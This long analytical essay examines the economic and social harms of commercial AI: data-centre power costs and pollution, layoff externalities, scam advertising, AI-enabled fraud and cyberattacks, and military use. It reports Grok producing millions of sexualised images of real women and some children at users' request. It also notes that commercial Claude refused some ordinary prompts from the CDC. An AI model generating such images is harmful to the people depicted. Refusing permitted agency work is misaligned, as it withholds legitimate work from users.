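A large data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households in disputes over utility bills. New demand on that scale raises the wholesale price of power. The utility may also have to build lines and substations, and all customers have historically shared that cost.

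The wholesale effect is clearest in PJM, the grid that covers Ohio and all or part of twelve other states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. A higher demand forecast raises the payment to existing plants as well as new ones, and electricity suppliers pass the charge on to their customers. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres.

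In the first half of 2026, these charges added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour, bringing it to $114.50. That was $38.34 more than a year earlier, so the charges account for less than a third of the increase. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on energy and transmission prices. Customers are also paying for data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that unbuilt centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centres contributed to the cost of the December 2025 auction.

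Most of this money goes to the owners of power plants, and data centres pay part of it. Suppose households buy 100 megawatt-hours at $40 each. A data centre then buys 20, which pushes the price up to $50, and households cut back to 98. Households lose $990. Producers gain $1,090 if the cost per megawatt-hour of generating the extra 18 rises steadily from $40 to $50. The $100 difference comes from the data centre, which pays that much more for its power than the power costs society.

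The price rise is therefore a transfer rather than a net loss, though it would count as harm if a household's dollar were given 1.5 times the weight of a shareholder's.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that obstacles outside the market are holding back new supply. High prices should eventually attract new power plants and come down again, but PJM also expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036, so the transfer could last for years.

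New power lines use up labour, steel and land. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $300 million but needs $400 million of grid upgrades. An owner who had to pay for the upgrades would not build it. If other customers pay, the owner builds it and society loses $100 million. Even more is wasted if the utility builds the lines and the data centre never opens.

### Ohio's 85% rule

Ohio has more than 200 data centres. In June 2025, the supply price of electricity rose by 10% to 35% for many of the state's households. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 that month, partly because of demand from data centres. Neither figure shows how much of the increase was due to data centres.

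AEP Ohio had also stopped connecting new data centres. In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered it to start again under a new tariff, which PUCO said would protect other customers from paying for underused lines. For up to 12 years, large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less. According to the law firm Vorys, the rule applies to new loads above 25 megawatts, and the previous minimum was 65%.

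If lines for a 100-megawatt data centre cost $10 million a year and the centre uses only 40 megawatts, other customers would pay $3.5 million of that under the old minimum and $1.5 million under the new one. They could still have to pay the whole cost if the centre closes when its contract ends and nobody else needs the lines. The tariff also does nothing about PJM's capacity charges. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they don't raise the price for everyone else.

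Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff and backed a rival proposal, which the Ohio Consumers' Counsel says would have shifted more of the cost to households. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked PUCO to reconsider. According to News From The States, the coalition called the tariff "a knee-jerk, reactive response" that unlawfully singles out one line of business, and said AEP had presented no formal studies to support its case. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also objected. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's own expert that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars.

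The complaint that the tariff discriminates against data centres is partly reasonable, since an abandoned steel mill would also leave unused power lines behind. WYSU (2025) reports that supporters of the tariff respond that data centres use far more energy than other industries. The Consumers' Counsel worried mainly that data centres might push for new capacity and then abandon it if the market changed. Abandoned capacity would be a real loss, and the tariff gives companies a reason not to request more than they expect to need.

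### What the pollution costs

Power plants that supply data centres also pollute. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the damage at about $25 billion a year for some 2,800 American data centres. Greenhouse gases account for 80% of this, and most of the rest comes from early deaths caused by fine particles in the air. Muller values climate damage at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the total falls to about $10 billion at $50 per ton.

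These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store company records. AI's share is $3.7 billion, according to TechBriefly's *Data center pollution costs could hit 25 billion as energy needs soar* (2026). Muller calculates that if AI raised US GDP by 0.5%, the pollution would offset only 2.4% of that gain. The 0.5% is an assumption, and GDP is a poor measure of welfare, but the gain would have to be about forty times smaller before pollution outweighed it. Pollution is an externality, but it is probably not large enough on its own to make AI as a whole do more harm than good.

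A single site can still do serious, avoidable harm. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus data centres in the Memphis area to train and run its models. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so xAI powers Colossus 2 with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. By July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts.

In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center...*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to measure nitrogen dioxide near xAI's turbines. Between April and July 2026, it rose by about half compared with the same days in the previous two years. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The pollution spread downwind and grew as xAI added turbines, and nearby power plants could not explain it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, of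 whom 76% are Black and two-thirds live in Tennessee. The nearest recently active official monitor is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, which authorised the turbines. Another standard assumption about how particles affect health raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the effects of ozone.

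Most of this harm is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction removes most nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, and the turbines without it produce 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides. Fitting it to all of them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. On a new turbine used for 30 years, each dollar spent on the treatment avoids about $1.50 to $1.60 of damage, but less than 30 cents of that benefit goes to Mississippi's residents. If only the one year a turbine stays at a site is counted, each dollar avoids just 18 cents of damage. So a state that considers only its own residents, or only the time a turbine spends on one site, will conclude that the treatment isn't worth the money.

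In the main model, the turbines cause about as much total air-pollution damage per megawatt-hour as power from the regional grid, some of which comes from coal. They are therefore not clearly worse for public health than a grid connection would have been, but they are clearly worse than they would be with treated exhaust. Treatment is feasible, since 14 of the turbines on the site already have it.

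The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 for installing gas turbines in Mississippi without air permits. xAI replied that it had relied on the state's regulator, which told it in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt but ruled that they are not. The NAACP seeks pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

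### The layoff trap

When a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker loses a wage and the company saves most of it. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies can end up worse off too, because laid-off workers are also customers.

Their model has *N* identical firms. AI can do a worker's job for *c* instead of the wage *w*, which saves the firm *s = w − c*. Each layoff reduces spending on the firms' products by:

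**ℓ = λ(1 − η)w**

Here *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on these products, and *η* is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits. The firms split total sales equally, so the firm that lays off the worker keeps the whole saving but bears only *ℓ/N* of the lost sales.

In a simple example, four firms employ ten workers each. A worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $40, so replacing one worker saves $60 a day. Workers spend 80% of their wages on the firms' products and have no income after a layoff. Each layoff therefore reduces total daily sales by $80, or $20 per firm. The firm that replaces the worker gains $40 a day, while its three rivals together lose $60. The table shows how one firm's daily profit changes.

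| This firm's choice | Rivals keep their workers | Rivals replace all their workers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all workers | $0 | –$600 |
| Replace all workers | +$400 | –$200 |

Replacing everyone leaves the firm $400 better off whatever its rivals do. All four firms therefore do it, and each ends up $200 a day worse off than if none had. Foreseeing this doesn't help, and a voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would gain by breaking it.

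In practice some tasks are harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a cost, set by *k*, that rises with the share of tasks a firm automates. Unless the answer falls below 0% or above 100%, the shares are:

**share each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N)/k**

**share that maximises the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k**

Suppose *k* is $100 and *ℓ* is only $40, because workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover a fifth of their lost wages. Each firm automates 50% of its tasks, although 20% would be best for the group. Compared with no automation, each firm earns $25 a day less at 50% but would earn $20 a day more at 20%.

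The remedy they derive is a tax on each automated task equal to the lost sales that fall on rivals:

**tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)**

In this example the tax is $30, which reduces automation from 50% to 20%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce automation, because neither changes whether replacing one more worker is profitable. Governments could spend the revenue on retraining. If more people then found good jobs, *ℓ* would fall and so would the tax.

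### What the trap depends on

Slow re-employment is the most important condition. If laid-off workers quickly found jobs at the same pay, *ℓ* would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, and the same formula would give a subsidy. The trap also requires competition, since a monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself. Finally, the share of the savings that owners spend on the firms' products must be too small to replace what laid-off workers no longer spend. In the second example, the problem would disappear if owners spent two-thirds of their profits on those products, because two-thirds of the $60 saving equals the $40 of lost sales.

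The model also assumes that AI produces exactly as much as the workers it replaces and that firms sell everything they make. Lower spending therefore reduces prices, not output, and people who still have an income get the same goods for less. The harm to rival firms is a pecuniary externality by the test applied to electricity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss, but their total includes only wages and profits. They acknowledge that when AI raises output, this kind of total understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

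The loss that counts under this test is the wasted time of people who can't find work. In the four-firm example, AI uses $40 of resources a day to do what a worker was already doing. If that worker soon produces $100 a day elsewhere, society gains $60 a day. If the worker is idle and gets nothing from the free time, society loses $40 a day. The loss could be larger in a real recession, when prices fall slowly and firms cut output instead.

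New kinds of work have usually replaced the jobs that machines took over. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but cite research showing that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that laid-off workers have large, lasting losses of earnings. Building data centres and power plants creates skilled jobs, but the Ohio Consumers' Counsel notes that relatively few remain once a data centre is finished.

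### A trap that firms could leave together

In the Layoff Trap, a firm gains by automating no matter what its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes local markets in which the best choice depends on what other firms do. A law office, for example, can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or pay per use for AI to do much of the team's work. The team costs the same however busy the office is, but with the team the office keeps more of each dollar of sales because it pays the AI supplier less.

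Suppose each office in a region sells $420 of services to clients elsewhere. An office with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales before paying $150 in wages, while an automated office keeps 70 cents before paying $50 in wages. Local workers spend 80% of their wages on local services, and the owners live outside the region.

| What other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
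|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $540 | $336 | $328 |
| Automate | $460 | $264 | $272 |

Firms earn $336 each if they all keep their teams and $272 each if they all automate. Either outcome can last, because no firm gains by being the only one to switch. Firms could move from one outcome to the other if enough of them expected the rest to follow.

The remedy can therefore be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. The payments would end once teams are back everywhere, whereas the Layoff Trap tax would have to continue as long as laid-off workers' lost spending hurt other firms. But rebuilding teams is expensive, and Banerjee and Wang find that if too few are left, it can be better to let automation continue.

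Their result also depends on whose welfare they count. They include the region's workers and the owners of its service firms, but not the profits of the distant AI supplier, which sells more when firms automate. Part of the region's loss is therefore a transfer to people elsewhere.

### How much of this has happened

The layoffs are real, but the trap has been shown only in models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports of more than 100,000 layoffs of technology workers in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because blaming AI makes a company look better than admitting to weak sales or earlier overhiring.

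*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 working paper by three Stanford researchers, is the best-known employment study. It used payroll records and found that generative AI had significantly reduced job opportunities for people aged 22 to 25. casilli.fr's *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* disputes this and argues that economists are looking for these workers in the wrong places. Even if the Stanford result is right, it does not show that young people's lost spending left employers worse off.

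Falling profits across an industry would be evidence for the trap if its firms were all cutting costs by replacing staff with AI. Competition could also lower profits by forcing firms to pass the savings on to customers, so researchers would need to show that lost wages had reduced demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs had not yet reached the scale or speed needed to produce this pattern. They suggest looking first at customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at the same time.

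## Commercial AI turned into a tool for crime and manipulation

Air pollution from data centres is a side effect, as is the loss of customers that other firms suffer when a company automates jobs. Fraudsters, blackmailers and propagandists intend to hurt or manipulate people, and many now do so with AI products that companies built for ordinary customers. The companies did not intend this use, but some of them earn money from it.

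### Why ordinary products make good weapons

Many AI products are *dual-use*, or useful for both harmless and harmful purposes. Software that identifies people who might want a hearing aid can also find people who might believe a false offer of Medicare benefits. Drug companies have to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reversed the goal of a commercial drug-design model so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. The model proposed thousands of compounds that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and doing so would have taken materials and skills that software doesn't provide.

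For most crime, the price of the capability matters as much as the capability itself. A fraud attempt pays when:

**chance of success × amount taken > cost of the attempt**

Suppose the average fraud victim loses $2,000 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Each attempt brings in $2 on average, so a fraudster who spends $5 on each one loses money and gives up. A system that raises the success rate to one in 200 by picking out likely victims makes each attempt worth $10. Software that cuts the cost to 50 cents makes even untargeted attempts profitable. Either change leads to crimes that would not otherwise have happened, even though the trick is the same.

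A company that sells AI software collects fees from criminals as well as honest customers, while the victims bear the losses. The company has little financial reason to keep criminals out unless courts, regulators or angry customers make it pay.

### Advertising that finds victims

An advertising system predicts which users will respond to an ad and shows it to them. This is useful when the ad is honest, but if the ad is a scam, the users most likely to respond are also the most likely to lose money. The system therefore finds victims for the fraudster, even though nobody designed it to. A user who clicks on one scam is likely to see more, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest.

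In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated its earnings from ads for scams and banned goods. The story is part of the prize-winning work collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that these ads would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these alone earned it about $7 billion a year. In May 2025 its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

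Meta's software had already flagged many of the advertisers. But Meta banned an advertiser only if the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more for ads. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, according to a document from that February. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads it thought carried the most legal risk.

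Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to provide a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

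Meta made these estimates for its own planning and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. They may well be too high, though, and reporters choose which documents to quote.

The revenue also gives a rough idea of victims' losses, because fraudsters stop buying ads that lose them money. If the advertisers behind the "higher risk" ads paid Meta $7 billion a year, they probably took more than that from users, unless many of them were honest. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). That figure excludes other countries and unreported losses.

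A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, suggests that Meta could have run fewer banned ads. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

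Horwitz also tested the system by buying ads that promised an absurd return of 10% a week. Meta's software offered to improve them with AI. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, dozens of whom got in touch.

### When it pays to remove a suspicious ad

Suppose an ad earns the platform $100 and has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. If it is fraudulent, its victims lose $500, so the expected loss to victims is $300. Running the ad is profitable for the platform but costs society $200 on average, counting the platform's $100 as a gain and assuming that nobody else benefits and the fraudster's takings don't count.

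The same rule gives the best threshold for society and the most profitable one for the platform:

**remove the ad if chance of fraud > revenue ÷ loss from a fraudulent ad**

Society loses $500, so its threshold is 20%. The platform counts only its own fines and lost business from a fraudulent ad. If those total $105, its threshold is about 95%. The table's last column leaves out this $105 because fines and lost business mostly move money to governments and competitors.

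| Chance of fraud | Platform's expected gain from running the ad | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $89.50 | $50 |
| 20% | $79 | $0 |
| 60% | $37 | –$200 |
| 95% | $0.25 | –$375 |
| 100% | –$5 | –$400 |

Meta may have had other reasons for choosing 95%. Banning an honest business costs that business sales, and a platform should take that into account. Suppose an honest ad is worth another $200 to the advertiser and its customers. The best threshold for society then rises to about 43%, so the platform should still remove the ad with a 60% chance of fraud. Keeping that ad would make sense only if an honest ad were worth more than $500 to the advertiser and its customers.

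Meta's higher prices for suspected fraudsters, which it calls "penalty bids", are a compromise between running an ad and removing it. Ten ads like the one above earn the platform $1,000 and cost victims $3,000. If the platform raises the price by 30% and three advertisers leave, it earns $910 and the victims' expected loss falls to $2,100. This fits Stone's account that Meta's tests led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But the victims would lose nothing if the platform removed all ten ads. A higher price may also drive out honest businesses first, since a fraudster who delivers nothing can often afford to pay more.

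### What followed the Reuters report

Two US senators asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into the matter. By September 2026 the FTC was considering a rule on advertising platforms. In its notice, the FTC accused them of profiting from ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026).

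On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, after a similar lawsuit by Santa Clara County, California. The state alleges that Meta knowingly used its account holders' data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office.

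Meta has had some success in court. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in one case that its terms of service never promised to shield users from all misleading content, which it called an "impossible task". In another case, brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads, a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

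The largest threat to Meta comes from the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, 2026, says that millions of scam ads drew billions of views in the EU. It also says that Meta did not properly assess recurring scam tactics, such as AI-generated content in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. Meta rejects the findings. It says that over the past year it took down 159 million ads and removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). These numbers show effort, but they don't measure how many scam ads got through.

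Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In the documents that Reuters saw, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, much less than it earned from them. A fine near the maximum would exceed those earnings.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualize photographs of real women and children. Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

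*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images, but its count also covered men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies about 23,000 in total, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing only for sampling error.

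X may have gained from the surge. Its head of product said on January 6 that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, although he didn't mention the images. Many of the women had never asked Grok for anything, so a company that measured only engagement would have missed the harm to them and recorded a success. There is no agreed way to put a monetary value on that harm, but any reasonable estimate would be large.

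The harm was also avoidable. On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

People could make such images before Grok. One of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes) held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A collection of videos can't be compared directly with nine days of images, but the gap is so large that most of the Grok images probably wouldn't exist if users had needed another tool. Grok was easy to use and part of a platform with a huge audience.

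Several governments responded within weeks. Malaysia and others banned Grok, though some lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on January 12 and decided in October to focus on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law.

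The British investigation covers only part of the problem. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the law did not cover images a chatbot makes in a private exchange. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British MP, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

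The EU bans companies from offering an AI system that can make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards against doing so (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Euronews (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed a new law. Large platforms already had to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. The Commission's investigation of X and Grok was still unresolved when the ban took effect. Vergnolle is right that an unenforced rule does little, but the ban also covers "nudifying" apps that don't belong to any large platform.

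### Impersonation with and without AI

Criminals also use AI to imitate the faces and voices of people their victims trust. In 2025, scammers made fake videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen for Instagram ads that drew investors into fraudulent WhatsApp groups (Fortune, 2025). Cloned voices allow similar deceptions by phone.

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC data that Bharwani and colleagues cite. They also cite the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which puts the figure for all internet scams and cybercrime that year at $148 billion. Both figures include crimes that didn't involve AI, so neither is an estimate of the harm AI did.

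A case described by Reuters shows how well impersonation can work with very simple methods. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and exploited her reputation in a scam that may not have needed AI. The hacker displayed a fake employment badge with her picture and boasted of her success with cryptocurrency. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, thought he was talking to a trusted friend and lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money.

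Only losses that would not have happened without an AI product count against it. Suppose criminals use a voice-cloning product in $500 million of fraud a year, but would have stolen $400 million with ordinary phone calls. The product then adds $100 million of losses a year. If it is worth $150 million a year to its maker and its other users, such as film dubbers and people who have lost their voices, it still does more good than harm.

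Reported US losses to scams that began on social media rose from $260 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to Xcelcor. It is hard to tell how much of that increase AI caused. AI became much better at imitating people over those years, but criminals also moved online for other reasons, and more victims may have reported their losses. A study comparing similar groups of criminals with and without AI tools would settle the question, but nobody can run one.

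### Influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to attract little attention.

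Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with traditional tactics. Governments forged documents and invented journalists long before chatbots existed. Writing large numbers of comments, the activity that AI makes easiest, seems to have achieved the least. ChatGPT probably made the campaigns quicker to run, especially in foreign languages, but it is much less clear that they would have failed without it.

It is also hard to say how much harm they did. An official denial is evidence that a claim reached many people, but not that those people believed it. OpenAI can see what people do with its own products, but it has limited means of tracking the effects elsewhere. Operators who lose their accounts can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run, and no company can then shut them out.

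### Faster and cheaper cyberattacks

Evidence that AI has increased crime is stronger for cyberattacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

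On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

An old technique can do much more damage if more people can afford to use it. In the fraud example at the start of this section, an untargeted attempt is profitable if it costs 50 cents but not if it costs $5. Ordinary precautions work by reducing the average return. If they lower the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, each attempt brings in an average of 40 cents, so even the 50-cent attempt loses money. But many small organisations, such as clinics and town councils, don't take those precautions, and attackers can now afford to target every one of these organisations.

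According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. Better detection or other causes could explain some of the increase, but a rise this large and sudden suggests that AI has added to the number of attacks rather than just replacing criminals' old tools. The number of reports doesn't measure the harm, which depends on what the attackers stole or damaged.

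### What defenders gain from the same tools

AI helps defenders too. A program that finds flaws in software lets the owner fix them before a criminal exploits them. Meta says it uses advanced AI to fight scammers. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort through 525,000 of Grok's images, far more than a few reporters could have checked by hand.

Better detection can also reduce the conflict between a platform's profits and its users' safety. Suppose a platform removes ads only when the chance of fraud is above 95%, and it has ten ads that each have a 60% chance of being fraudulent. It runs all ten and earns $1,000. Six turn out to be fraudulent, which costs the platform $630 in fines and lost business and leaves it with $370, while victims lose $3,000. If a new detector identifies those six with certainty, the platform removes them and keeps $400 from the other four, and nobody loses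 money to a scam.

The platform's profit rises by only $30. By the table's accounting, society gains $2,400, because victims avoid losing $3,000 while the platform gives up $600 of revenue. A platform would therefore refuse to pay $100 for a detector worth far more to everyone else. According to Reuters, one of Meta's documents shows that the company shelved anti-scam measures that had worked in internal tests. The measures aren't described, so we can't tell whether cost was the reason.

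Criminals also adapt. Consultants hired by Meta to study its Chinese business found that advertisers used AI to create fake documents in case Meta tried to verify their identities. Identity checks, one of the remedies the European Commission proposes, may therefore need regular and expensive improvements.

Even when defences succeed, AI fraud also has a cost that fraud statistics don't include. Suppose criminals spend $1 million on a new AI tool, and banks respond by spending $20 million on software that stops every attempt. Victims lose nothing, so reported fraud doesn't change, but society has used up $21 million of labour and equipment and is no better off.

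## Commercial AI used by armed forces and police

Armies and police forces can buy commercial AI products openly, while criminals have to hide how they use them. Much military and police use is office work, but these forces also use AI to decide whom to watch, arrest or attack, which can fall under Critch and Russell's category of state weaponisation. Unlike fraud, this use may be lawful, and it may protect more people than it hurts.

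### How an office product reaches the battlefield

The simplest way for a military to obtain commercial AI is a cloud contract, under which a company such as Microsoft rents it storage, computing power and tools that transcribe and translate speech. Call centres use the same tools on customers' complaints, but an intelligence unit can run them on intercepted phone calls and search the text for names or suspicious phrases. Analysts then combine the results with other records, such as a phone's location, to decide whom to investigate or strike. A company that sells only transcription may therefore help choose a target, and a mistranslated word can affect every later step.

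Government agencies often get language models through intermediaries. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

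Government customers need adapted versions of commercial models because the ordinary versions refuse some government work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

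The Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). One may have been the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the raid. These reports suggest that a commercial model played some part in the raid, but not that it chose a target or guided a weapon.

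### What the maker can see afterwards

Anthropic's safeguards for the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change a model or switch it off once it is running on Pentagon systems. Anthropic's terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce either ban.

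Microsoft also has limited knowledge of how its military customers use its services. Its 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud drew on Microsoft's own communications and financial statements, according to Al Jazeera's *Why has Microsoft cut Israel off from some of its services?*. Such records can show that a customer bought a lot of storage, but not what it stored.

A military has good reasons to keep secrets from its suppliers, but this secrecy means an AI company may first learn of a harmful use of its product from a journalist. It also lets the company avoid learning things that might oblige it to give up a profitable contract.

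### The Israeli military and Microsoft

The best-documented case is the Israeli military's use of commercial AI, which the Associated Press (AP) investigated using internal documents, data, and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees (AP, in Fortune, 2025). This use rose nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence, and it has called AI a "game changer" for finding targets faster (AP, in the Inquirer).

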